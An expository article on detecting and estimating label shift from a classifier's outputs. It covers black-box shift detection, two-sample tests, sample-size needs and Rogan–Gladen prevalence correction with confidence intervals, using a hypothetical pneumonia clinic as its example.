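# Detecting and estimating label shift from a classifier's outputs

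## What can a model's outputs show when no true labels arrive?

Label shift is a change in how common each class is in a population, while the members of each class still look the way they did before. It is a persistent problem for classifiers, which are programs that assign each input (an X-ray, an email, a photograph) to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier learns from examples whose true classes people have already established, but once in use it may run for months before anyone establishes the true class of a new case. In the meantime, a disease may spread or the volume of spam may double. Under certain assumptions, the classifier's own predictions are enough to detect the change, estimate the new class frequencies and adjust the classifier.

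*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces the problem with a hypothetical clinic. In August, a team trains a model to predict pneumonia from the previous year's chest X-rays, in which 0.1% of the patients have the disease. For several months the model flags about 0.1% of new patients, but in January it flags 5% of the last week's patients. The model is the same, so the X-rays must have changed. The team now needs to know what share of January's patients has pneumonia and whether the predictions are still reliable. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true share is above 5%, since a model trained on data in which pneumonia was rare should tend to predict "healthy" when an X-ray is ambiguous. Whether they are right depends on what kind of change took place.

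True diagnoses would show whether the predictions are correct, but they are often missing. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) report that labels after deployment are often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable. They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, reports the same difficulty and adds a problem specific to clinics, where the model's recommendation may change the treatment and therefore the outcome that would have served as the label. The review also describes a workaround in which a language model extracts substitute diagnoses from radiology reports, though those labels have their own errors.

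### The basic terms

The *source data* are the labelled data on which a team trains and validates a classifier. The *target data* are the unlabelled data that the classifier receives in use, here the X-rays from January. In the notation used here, x is an input, y is its true class, p denotes probabilities in the source, and q denotes probabilities in the target. The *class prior*, or prevalence, is the share of cases that belong to a class. In this example, p(pneumonia) is 0.1%, and the clinic wants to know q(pneumonia). The *importance weight* of a class is the ratio w(y) = q(y)/p(y). If 6.2% of January's patients had pneumonia, the weight for pneumonia would be 62.

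A *soft prediction* is a vector of class probabilities. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an iris flower that receives a 70% chance of being setosa, 10% versicolor and 20% virginica. The *hard prediction*, written ŷ, is a single class, usually the most probable one, which here is setosa.

A *confusion matrix* records how often each true class receives each prediction in the source data. Lipton and colleagues give no error rates for their clinic, so suppose that 100,000 source patients divide as follows:

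| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No pneumonia | 20 | 99,880 | 99,900 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients that the classifier flags, here 80% (80 out of 100). *Specificity* is the share of healthy patients that it does not flag, here 99.98%. Both are calculated within a true class, but a patient with a positive result usually wants to know the share of flagged patients who are ill (the *positive predictive value*), which also happens to be 80% in this table.

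*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a confidence of 0.7 to each of ten cases and gets seven right, which makes it perfectly calibrated on those ten. With more than two classes, the word has several meanings. The weakest covers only the top class, a stricter one covers each class separately, and *canonical calibration* requires the whole vector of probabilities to be right, so that flowers with the 70/10/20 prediction divide 70/10/20 among the three species. Each kind of calibration holds relative to some population, so scores that matched the frequencies in August may not match them in January.

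### Two ways for a population to change

The joint distribution of inputs and classes has two equivalent factorisations:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y) = p(x) p(y | x)

The joint distribution p(x, y) can be written as p(y) p(x | y), which corresponds to drawing a class and then an input from that class, or as p(x) p(y | x), which corresponds to drawing an input and then a class for it. *Label shift* changes p(y) and keeps p(x | y), so the new distribution is q(x, y) = q(y) p(x | y). *Covariate shift* changes p(x) and keeps p(y | x), so the new distribution is q(x, y) = q(x) p(y | x). Dolin and colleagues give seasonal flu as an example of label shift and a change in patient demographics as an example of covariate shift.

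The choice matters because the two assumptions contradict each other in ordinary cases. Lipton and colleagues imagine a model whose only input is whether the patient coughs. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia, but during an epidemic the probability of pneumonia given a cough may rise substantially. Under covariate shift, that probability stays fixed by definition.

Causal direction is the usual guide to whether to expect label shift or covariate shift. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect carries no information about how common the cause is, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. In the paper's handwriting example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so the class causes the input. A classifier that predicts the class from the image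 is therefore predicting a cause from its effect (*anticausal* prediction). If people start writing 7s more or less often, the appearance of a 7 stays the same, and this is label shift. Where the input causes the class, the same argument implies that p(y | x) stays the same when p(x) changes, which is covariate shift.

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result would not change, so a biopsy-confirmed melanoma counts as a cause of how the lesion looks. A doctor's visual rating of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" would change, so there the image causes the label. The pneumonia example is less clear-cut under this test than it first appears, because its labels indicate whether a physician diagnosed pneumonia. If the physician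 judged from the X-ray alone, the image caused the label, but if the physician also ordered blood tests and cultures, the label comes closer to recording the disease itself. Castro and colleagues find the same ambiguity in labels from radiology reports.

Even in a clearly anticausal task, p(x | y) can change. A new strain could produce different marks on the lungs, for example, although the disease still causes the image. According to *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), the old model remains usable after a change in prevalence alone, with some loss of statistical efficiency, but a symptom that the disease now produces differently is no longer a sound basis for detecting the disease. Several such changes may also happen together.

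### Why unlabelled data are not enough

The clinic example shows why some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. To keep the arithmetic exact, suppose the model flags a patient exactly when a certain shadow appears on the X-ray. From the unlabelled January data, we then learn only that 5% of the X-rays show the shadow. At least three explanations of what happened in January fit that fact.

Under label shift, the shadow still appears in 80% of ill patients and 0.02% of healthy ones, so the true share q of patients with pneumonia satisfies 0.80 q + 0.0002 (1 − q) = 0.05, which gives about 6.2%. Under covariate shift, 80% of patients with the shadow still have pneumonia, as do 0.02% of those without it, so the true share is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.0002, or about 4.0%. The clinic may instead have bought a new scanner that puts the shadow on 4.9% of healthy patients' X-rays, while pneumonia stayed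 exactly as rare as it was in August.

| Account of January | True share with pneumonia | Share of flagged patients who have it | Share of pneumonia cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 6.2% | 99.6% | 80% |
| Covariate shift | 4.0% | 80% | 99.5% |
| New scanner, same prevalence | 0.1% | 1.6% | 80% |

So the suspicion that the true rate exceeds 5% is correct under label shift and wrong under the other two accounts. The model's usefulness also depends on which account is true. Under label shift, almost every flag is right, but missed cases rise from 20 to about 1,245 per 100,000 patients. With the new scanner, nearly every flag is a false alarm. More X-rays of the same kind would not help distinguish the three accounts, since all of them imply the same 5% flag rate.

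Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, states that many joint distributions of inputs and classes share the same distribution of inputs, so unlabelled data cannot distinguish between them. In particular, unlabelled data cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. However, they can sometimes rule out label shift, which requires the target inputs to be a mixture of the source classes. In the X-ray example, a week in which 90% of X-rays showed the shadow would rule out label shift, because only 80% would show it even if every patient had pneumonia. Unlabelled data can never confirm label shift, because covariate shift is compatible with any mix of inputs that the source covers.

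Counting the flagged patients gives a prevalence of 5%, which is wrong under all three accounts. Averaging the calibrated soft predictions gives 4.0%, and Tasche shows that this average is valid under covariate shift. A team that uses its model's average score to estimate prevalence is in effect assuming covariate shift, and will report too few cases in an epidemic that behaves like label shift.

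*Factorizable joint shift* is a broader assumption that covers both label shift and covariate shift. It lets the ratio q(x, y)/p(x, y) be any product of a function of x and a function of y, which amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. An earlier paper by Tasche found that, without further constraints, unlabelled data do not determine the class frequencies under this model. His *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) extends the theory beyond categorical labels. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) studies *sparse joint shift*, which allows the labels and a few features to change together. This model is identifiable, meaning that the data single out one answer, provided the remaining features keep their behaviour and differ enough from case to case.

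### From predictions to class frequencies

Under label shift the predictions obey a simple equation. The true class influences a prediction only through the input, so the chance that a member of class y receives prediction ŷ is an average over the inputs typical of that class:

q(ŷ | y) = Σₓ p(ŷ | x) q(x | y) = Σₓ p(ŷ | x) p(x | y) = p(ŷ | y)

The first step holds because the model is fixed, so p(ŷ | x) is the same in August and January. The second step uses the label-shift assumption. (For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum.) In medical terms, sensitivity and specificity do not change with prevalence. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021) teach this as a working rule in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, but note that study design and population factors can make both vary with prevalence in practice.

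Adding up over the true classes then gives the identity on which estimation under label shift rests:

q(ŷ) = Σᵧ p(ŷ | y) q(y)

Counting the predictions in the target data gives the left side, q(ŷ). The labelled source data give p(ŷ | y), the confusion matrix with the entries for each true class scaled to sum to one. Only the class priors q(y) are unknown, so k classes give k equations in k unknowns. The 6.2% above is the solution for k = 2. In terms of the weights w(y) = q(y)/p(y), the same identity is q(ŷ) = Σᵧ p(ŷ, y) w(y).

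Reducing an X-ray to a one-bit prediction loses some information but preserves the label shift assumption. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, shows that label shift between two populations persists under any such reduction of the inputs, whereas covariate shift generally does not. In his example, the source inputs come from two overlapping bell curves and the target inputs are centred elsewhere. Covariate shift holds exactly for the full input, yet an estimate from thresholded predictions misses the true class share. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, show that label shift persists under any mapping of the input, including random ones. Soft predictions therefore work too, because a *soft confusion matrix* treats each prediction as a random draw from the probability vector.

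Lipton and colleagues need three conditions for the identity to yield the right answer:

1. Label shift holds: q(x | y) = p(x | y) for every input and class.
2. Every class in the target also occurs in the source: wherever q(y) > 0, p(y) > 0.
3. The confusion matrix is invertible.

If a class is missing from the source data, nobody has measured how the classifier treats its members, so the sum lacks a term. Invertibility means that no class's pattern of predictions is a weighted combination of the other classes' patterns. If a model responded identically to viral and bacterial pneumonia, the equations would determine their combined share but not the share of each. Garg and colleagues prove that this kind of independence makes the solution unique, and that without it some cases have more than one solution. A soft confusion matrix can be invertible even when the model never ranks some rare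 class first, because that class's scores may still rise slightly for its true members.

For two classes, invertibility fails only when sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 100%, as they do for a coin toss. PSA density, a screening measure for prostate cancer, can come close. At one cutoff in an example from Monaghan and colleagues, it flagged 489 of 499 men with clinically significant cancer but also 1,400 of 1,663 men without it, a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%. If the prevalence in such a group doubled from 23% to 46%, the share of flagged men would rise only from 87% to 91%. The equation would still have a unique solution, but a small error in the flagged share would greatly change the estimated prevalence.

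A classifier can be inaccurate or poorly calibrated and still be useful for estimating label shift, as long as its errors are stable and have been measured. Before deployment, the source data are enough to check whether its confusion matrix is invertible, but not whether the label shift assumption will hold afterward.

The identity supports three tasks. *Detection* means deciding whether the class priors have changed. Under the three conditions, the distribution of predictions changes exactly when the priors do, so a statistical comparison of old and new predictions can detect the change. Even when the label shift assumption fails, a real change in a fixed model's outputs proves that the inputs changed somehow, though not that prevalence did. *Estimation* means computing q(y) or w(y), and it requires all three conditions. *Correction* means producing a classifier suited to the target, by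 retraining with the weights or by adjusting the existing outputs, and any error in the estimate carries over into it. Lipton and colleagues warn that correcting when no shift has occurred may damage the classifier, and propose correcting only after a shift is detected. Correction can also do harm when the shift is misidentified. If pneumonia really has become 62 times as common, the clinic should flag more of the ambiguous X-rays, but if the cause is a new scanner, the same adjustment adds false alarms to a week in which 98% of the flags were already wrong.

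## How can predictions alone reveal that the population has changed?

The simplest way to look for label shift is to compare the predictions a model makes now with those it made before deployment. Lipton and colleagues call this *black-box shift detection* (BBSD), because it requires the model's outputs but no access to its inner workings. It has three steps:

1. Before deployment, run the model on labelled source data that played no part in its training, and store the predictions.
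2. After deployment, collect the predictions for a batch of new cases, such as one week's patients.
3. Apply a *two-sample test*, which assesses whether two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution.

The stored predictions must come from held-out data. Models tend to be more confident on their own training examples, so comparing new predictions with predictions on those examples could show a difference even if the population hasn't changed.

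A two-sample test produces a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two distributions were identical. A team that works at the 5% significance level raises an alarm when p falls below 0.05, so it will get a false alarm in about one in twenty comparisons where nothing has changed. If the team tests every week, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each test. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2021) develops a procedure for detecting label shift when cases arrive one at a time.

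### Tests for hard and soft predictions

The standard test for hard predictions is Pearson's chi-squared test. It compares the number of cases in each predicted class with the number expected if both samples had the same proportions, summing (observed − expected)²/expected over all the counts. Suppose a model predicts "positive" for 100 of 1,000 source cases and 130 of 1,000 new ones. Equal proportions would mean 115 positives and 885 negatives in each sample, so every count differs from its expected value by 15 and the statistic is about 4.42. With two classes, the test is equivalent to a z-test for the difference in proportions. Here, the difference of 3 percentage points divided by its standard error of 1.43 points gives z ≈ 2.1, and z² is again 4.42. The p-value is about 0.035, so the rise from 10% to 13% is just significant at the 5% level.

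Soft predictions are continuous, and the usual test for them is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. It compares the share of each sample that scores at or below every threshold, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. A ten-class model produces ten scores per case, so the team runs ten KS tests, each of which could raise a false alarm. The *Bonferroni correction* compensates by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so the team raises an alarm only if at least one p-value is below 0.05/10 = 0.005. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% even when the scores depend on one another, as softmax scores do because they sum to one.

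The correction makes the test less sensitive. With 1,000 cases in each sample, a single KS test needs a gap of about 6 points, but if ten tests are run and corrected, each needs a gap of nearly 8. The chi-squared test in the example needed less than 3. However, only cases that cross the decision threshold affect the chi-squared test, whereas a KS test can detect a larger gap anywhere in the range of scores.

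### What a change in outputs proves

Section 1 gave three conditions for inferring class priors from predictions: label shift, no new classes in the target, and an invertible confusion matrix. Under these conditions, Lipton and colleagues prove that the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the class priors change.

Each class has a fixed pattern of predictions, and the overall distribution of predictions is a mixture of these patterns weighted by the class priors. If the priors stay the same, so does the mixture. Conversely, suppose two different sets of priors gave the same mixture. Subtracting one mixture from the other would give a combination of class patterns that equals zero, although some of its coefficients are nonzero. At least one class's pattern would then be a weighted combination of the others, which invertibility rules out. The proof also needs the condition on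 new classes, because an unknown class whose pattern matched the existing mixture could appear without changing the distribution of predictions.

The same argument applies to the KS tests, with average scores in place of predicted labels. When the soft confusion matrix is invertible, any change in the priors changes the average of at least one score, and therefore that score's distribution.

Even if the label shift assumption does not hold, a change in the distribution of the classifier's outputs proves that the distribution of its inputs has changed. If the output distribution stays the same, the same share of inputs falls into each output category, but the input distribution, the class priors and the classifier's accuracy may still have changed.

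The test would miss some changes in the population. In August, the pneumonia clinic's model flagged 80 of 100 ill patients and 20 healthy ones per 100,000 patients. Suppose the disease becomes twice as common, but a new strain produces the telltale shadow in only 40% of ill patients instead of 80%. The model still flags 80 ill patients and about 20 healthy ones, so the flag rate stays the same while missed cases rise from 20 to 120. A test on these yes-or-no outputs could not detect the change, even with unlimited data.

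### How many cases the test needs

Even when label shift holds, errors in the classifier hide part of the change. With two classes and a prevalence of q, the share of cases that the model flags is

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × q

When prevalence changes, the share of cases flagged changes by that amount multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. If sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 95%, the factor is 0.75, so a rise in the flagged share from 10% to 13% would correspond to a rise in prevalence of 4 percentage points, from 6.7% to 10.7%.

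The required sample size grows roughly with the inverse square of this factor, and somewhat faster when false positives add noise. The table shows how many cases each sample needs for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in true prevalence from 10% to 13% at the 5% significance level, under the usual normal approximation.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Factor | Flagged share | Cases per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
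| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 10.0% → 13.0% | 1,770 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.85 | 13.5% → 16.1% | 3,040 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.70 | 17.0% → 19.1% | 5,260 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.50 | 30.0% → 31.5% | 14,850 |

Even with a perfect classifier, reliably detecting a rise from 10% to 13% takes more than the 1,000 cases per sample in the earlier example. Samples of that size would produce a significant result only slightly more than half the time. The clinic's jump from 0.1% to 5% is much easier to detect, because a week with 200 patients would produce about ten flags when the staff would expect fewer than one.

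*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) finds the same dependence in simulations where one class grows from 50% to 52% of the population. Tests that relied on unlabelled inputs had little power when those inputs were few and loosely related to the class. The best of these tests quickly approached 100% power when the inputs were plentiful and closely related to the class.

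Very large samples create the opposite problem, because even trivial changes become statistically significant. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions are exactly equal, which is rarely true of real populations, and the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With a million cases in each sample, a rise from 10.0% to 10.1% gives a p-value of about 0.02, though few teams would act on so small a change. A p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. It is therefore better to report the change with a confidence interval (0.2 to 5.8 points in the example of 1,000 cases) and to decide in advance how large a change would justify action.

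### Experiments on digits and photographs

Lipton and colleagues tested BBSD in 2018 on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They divided the images at random into training, validation and test sets of 20,000 each, then removed a fraction of the 5s from the training and validation sets. Removing half of them makes 5s about twice as common in the test set as in the other two. They trained a small neural network to recognise the digits and used a KS test to compare its outputs on the validation and test sets.

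When the researchers removed nothing, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the false-alarm rate is correct. When they removed half of the 5s, BBSD detected the shift more often than a kernel test, which compares the images themselves by measuring similarity between pairs. BBSD did almost as well as an oracle that compared the true labels, which a real monitor would not have. The shift satisfied the label-shift assumption by construction, so the experiment measures the test's power under ideal conditions.

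Longer training also increased the power of the test. As power increased, so did the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. This value measures how far the matrix is from being non-invertible and plays a role similar to the factor in the table above. A team can compute it from source data alone and use it to compare candidate models as shift detectors before deployment.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) then examined in *Failing Loudly* how well such tests work when the label shift assumption does not hold. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and simulated ten kinds of shift. These included pixel noise, rotated and enlarged images, adversarial images (altered to fool the model), the removal of one class, and combinations of these. Most shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They ran every test at the 5% significance level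 on samples of 10 to 10,000 target images and averaged the results over five random splits.

They also varied what the test compared. Besides the classifier's outputs, they tried raw pixels, several ways of compressing an image into 32 numbers, and a *domain classifier*, which is a second model trained to tell source images from target images. For some of these methods, the table gives the share of simulated shifts each one detected.

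| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft predictions (KS tests) | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Hard predictions (chi-squared test) | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels (KS tests) | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier's accuracy | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Compressed images from an untrained network (kernel test) | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |

Soft predictions did best overall, and converting them to hard labels lost much of the signal. The removal of one class, the only pure label shift in the study, was among the hardest shifts to detect. The KS tests on soft predictions detected it in 7% of trials with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. By contrast, they detected the strongest image distortions in 97% of trials with 1,000 images.

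Much of the difference is probably due to the small size of some of these label shifts. Removing a tenth of one digit's examples lowers its share from about 10% to 9.1%, a drop about as large as the standard error of that share in a sample of 1,000. The overall percentages also depend on the mix of shifts the researchers chose to simulate, so they are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often a monitor will succeed in use.

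Some of the shifts that the tests found were harmless. MNIST's official training and test sets differ significantly, partly because the 6s in the training set lean slightly to the right. In another dataset, the source and target images showed objects from opposite sides. The tests detected the change, but the classifier remained as accurate as before. Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking for harm by obtaining true labels for the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target. This still requires some labels, but far fewer than a full evaluation.

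### Shifts that the outputs miss

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that the inputs could change while the classifier's outputs stayed the same, but speculated that this would be extremely rare unless someone arranged it deliberately. Later studies on medical images found cases that nobody had arranged.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy using a dataset of 130,486 retinal images. They simulated changes in the patient population and ran KS tests on the model's outputs. With 100 images, the tests always detected a shift to patients who also had other conditions, such as cataract or glaucoma. The tests failed to detect a shift in patients' sex or a shift to Latin American patients, who already formed the majority of the source. A domain classifier detected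 the shift in sex in 79% of trials, but needed 30,000 training images.

The missed shifts would have done little damage here. The model caught 66% of the cases that needed referral among women, among men and among Latin American patients, the same as in the whole test set. The changes missed by a test that responds only to changes in predictions may be mostly irrelevant to the task, in which case missing them would be almost an advantage.

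BBSD can miss shifts that reduce accuracy. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tested it on three such shifts at a 10% significance level. With 50 cases, the largest sample they used, it detected 87% of shifts between hospitals in images of lymph-node tissue and 46% in heart-disease records. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs built to resemble CIFAR-10, it detected only 12%, barely above the 10% false-alarm rate expected with no shift. A model can lose accuracy while predicting each class about as often as before, for instance if its new errors in one direction offset those in the other. Larger samples might still have revealed a difference.

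Nguyen and colleagues propose monitoring disagreement instead. Their method generates many plausible variants of the model's last layer and measures how often the variants' predictions differ from the model's. With 50 cases, it detected 74% of the CIFAR-10.1 shifts, although its results varied considerably from run to run.

Another remedy is to compare the inputs as well. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) tested both approaches on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images. KS tests on the outputs were clearly best at detecting changes in prevalence, while tests on image features found fewer than half of these changes on average. The feature tests did better on other shifts. The output tests detected less than 5% of changes in the proportion of men and women among chest X-ray patients. With 250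 mammography exams, they detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, compared with at least 80% for nearly all the feature tests. Running both kinds of test with a joint Bonferroni correction detected over 80% of nearly every type of shift with 1,000 images.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a similar pair of detectors, a KS test on the classifier's scores and a kernel test on its internal representations. Both compare recent cases with a fixed reference sample. A reference updated with new data could gradually absorb a slow drift and hide it.

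Dependence between cases is another difficulty because standard p-values assume independence. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulates a monitor at each of several clinical sites and replaces the standard KS p-value with one from a *permutation test*, which repeatedly shuffles cases between the old and new samples and counts how often the shuffled samples differ by at least as much as the real ones. This solves the problem of small batches, but shuffling single cases does not by itself account for dependence. The mammography exams contained four images each, so Roschewitz and colleagues kept each exam together when they sampled and shuffled. Treating the images as independent would have overstated the evidence and raised too many false alarms.

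### A test built for label shift

A two-sample test looks for any difference between two sets of predictions. A team willing to assume label shift can instead test specifically for a change in the class priors. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a *likelihood-ratio test* that compares how well the original priors fit the new data with how well the best-fitting priors do. A later section covers the algorithm that finds the best-fitting priors.

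Under label shift, the new priors make an input x more or less probable by the factor

q(x)/p(x) = Σᵧ w(y) p(y | x)

where w(y) is the importance weight and p(y | x) is the model's soft prediction. Suppose the original prevalence is 10% and the best-fitting one is 13%. The weights are then 1.3 for the positive class and 0.967 for the negative class. A patient with a score of 0.9 is 1.27 times as probable under the new priors, while a patient with a score of 0.02 is 0.97 times as probable. Adding the logarithms of these factors over all patients and doubling the total gives the test statistic. If the priors have not changed, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom for k classes, so a large value is evidence of a change.

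Saerens and colleagues tried the test on artificial data with two classes. They trained a neural network on 500 cases of each class and applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases in which one class made up 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, with ten repetitions at each proportion. At the 1% significance level, the test detected the change in every repetition at all eight shifted proportions and gave no false alarms at 50%. These shifts were easy to detect because even the smallest, 10 percentage points, was about six times the standard error of a proportion in a sample of that size. Ten repetitions are also too few to verify a false-alarm rate of 1%.

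The likelihood-ratio test also depends on calibration in a way that BBSD does not. BBSD compares the model's outputs on two samples, so a model that always overstates the risk does so in both, and the error causes no false alarm. The likelihood-ratio test treats each score as a true probability. If a model's scores average 12% in a population where the prevalence is 10%, the best-fitting prior will be above 10% even when nothing has changed, and with enough data the test will report a shift. In the experiment, the network's errors pulled the estimates towards 50%, so a true share of 10% was estimated as 14.7%. The only test sets without a shift had a true share of exactly 50%, where this pull could not cause a false alarm.

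## How is prevalence estimated from an imperfect test?

After a monitor detects a change, the next task is to estimate the new prevalence. Epidemiologists have already solved the two-class version of this problem, because a screening test is also a classifier. Rogan and Gladen published the standard solution in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and Buck and Gart published related formulas in 1966.

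### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Epidemiologists call the share of people who test positive the *apparent prevalence*. It corresponds to the flagged share in the previous section, and solving that section's equation for the true prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false-positive rate, and the division undoes the shrinkage that the test's errors cause. (With more than two classes, inverting the confusion matrix takes the place of this division.)

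Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 14% of people test positive. The estimated prevalence is (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 10.6%. Among 1,000 people, the 140 positive results would then consist of about 95 true positives and 45 false ones. If the specificity were 98% instead, the estimate would be 13.6%, so an error of three percentage points in the specificity changes the estimate by about three percentage points.

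The apparent prevalence is biased upwards when the condition is rare and downwards when it is common. For this test, false positives and false negatives cancel only when exactly a third of the population is ill.

If only 3% of people test positive, the formula gives −2.4%. A specificity of 95% implies that 5% would test positive even if nobody were ill, so the data conflict with the assumed specificity. If the apparent prevalence exceeds the sensitivity, the formula gives more than 100%. Analysts usually replace negative estimates with 0% and estimates above 100% with 100%.

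Correcting for test error can produce negative prevalence estimates with real data. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) cites an Australian study of *Helicobacter pylori* infection that reported only apparent prevalences. Correcting them would have produced negative estimates for two age groups. In such a case, Flor and colleagues advise against correcting until someone has checked that the sensitivity and specificity apply to the population being studied.

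Chance is the other possible explanation. If the 95% specificity was estimated from 200 healthy people, 10 of whom tested positive, a positive rate of 3% among 1,000 new people is only about 1.2 standard errors below the expected minimum of 5%. If it was estimated from 2,000 healthy people, the gap is about 2.7 standard errors, and the test probably behaves differently in the new population.

### Three sources of uncertainty

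The estimate combines three measured proportions, and each has its own sampling error. Write r for the apparent prevalence among n people, Se for the sensitivity measured on n₁ people known to be ill, Sp for the specificity measured on n₀ people known to be healthy, and q for the estimated prevalence. If the three samples are independent, the variance is approximately

Var(q) ≈ [ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − q)² Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ + q² Se(1 − Se)/n₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

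This comes from the *delta method*, which treats the estimator as a straight line near the measured values and adds up the effect of a small error in each. The weights (1 − q)² and q² show why specificity matters so much for rare conditions, because nearly everyone is healthy and therefore a potential false positive. In the example with a prevalence of 10.6%, an error of one percentage point in the specificity moves the estimate by about 1.05 points, but the same error in the sensitivity moves it by only 0.12.

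Suppose the survey covered 1,000 people and the validation study covered 200 ill and 200 healthy ones.

| Source of uncertainty | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Apparent prevalence (1,000 people surveyed) | 38% |
| Specificity (200 healthy people) | 60% |
| Sensitivity (200 ill people) | 2% |

The standard error is 2.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.5% to 14.7%. Treating the sensitivity and specificity as exactly known would narrow the interval to 8.1% to 13.1%. Surveying a million people would not help much, since the validation study alone leaves a margin of 3.2 points on either side.

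A better use of money is to validate the test on more healthy people. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive an approximate rule for dividing a fixed number of validation cases when both error rates are low:

n₀/n₁ ≈ (1/r − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

Here the ratio is about 4.3, so 400 validation cases should include roughly 325 healthy people and 75 ill ones. This split lowers the standard error from 2.1 to 1.9 points without adding cases.

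### Better intervals

The variance formula is unreliable when the validation study is small or finds no errors. If 30 healthy people all test negative, the measured specificity is 100% and its estimated variance is zero, even though 30 people are too few to rule out false positives.

Lang and Reiczigel published a remedy in 2014. Their method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each validation sample, so 30 out of 30 becomes 31 out of 32, or 96.9% with a standard error of 3.1 points. For a 95% interval, it also adds about two of each to the survey. It then recalculates the estimate and its variance, shifts the centre of the interval slightly and cuts off anything below 0% or above 100%. For the survey of 1,000 people, it gives an interval of 6.0% to 14.4%. The method requires the sizes of the validation samples, so it can't be used if a manufacturer reports only that its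 test is "99.5% specific".

The Bayesian alternative treats prevalence, sensitivity and specificity as unknown proportions. It starts with a *prior distribution* for each (not the same thing as a class prior), which describes how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is before the data are seen. It then gives more weight to combinations of values that make the observed counts likely. The estimated prevalence can't be negative because every combination has a prevalence between 0 and 1. When 3% of people test positive and the measured specificity is 95%, the method gives more weight to combinations with a prevalence near zero and a specificity above 95%.

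Flor and colleagues compared the methods on almost a million simulated data sets. They drew 1,000 combinations of prevalence, sensitivity, specificity and sample sizes, and simulated each one 1,000 times. A 95% interval should contain the true prevalence in 95% of the repetitions. The intervals from three traditional methods that treat sensitivity and specificity as known contained it much less often, and so did Rogan and Gladen's own interval. The Lang–Reiczigel and Bayesian intervals both came close to 95%, and the Bayesian ones were slightly shorter.

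The choice made less difference to the estimates themselves, except in the 4% of data sets where the Rogan–Gladen formula gave an impossible value. The Bayesian estimates were clearly better in those data sets. Rare conditions contributed little to these averages, though, because the simulated prevalences were spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

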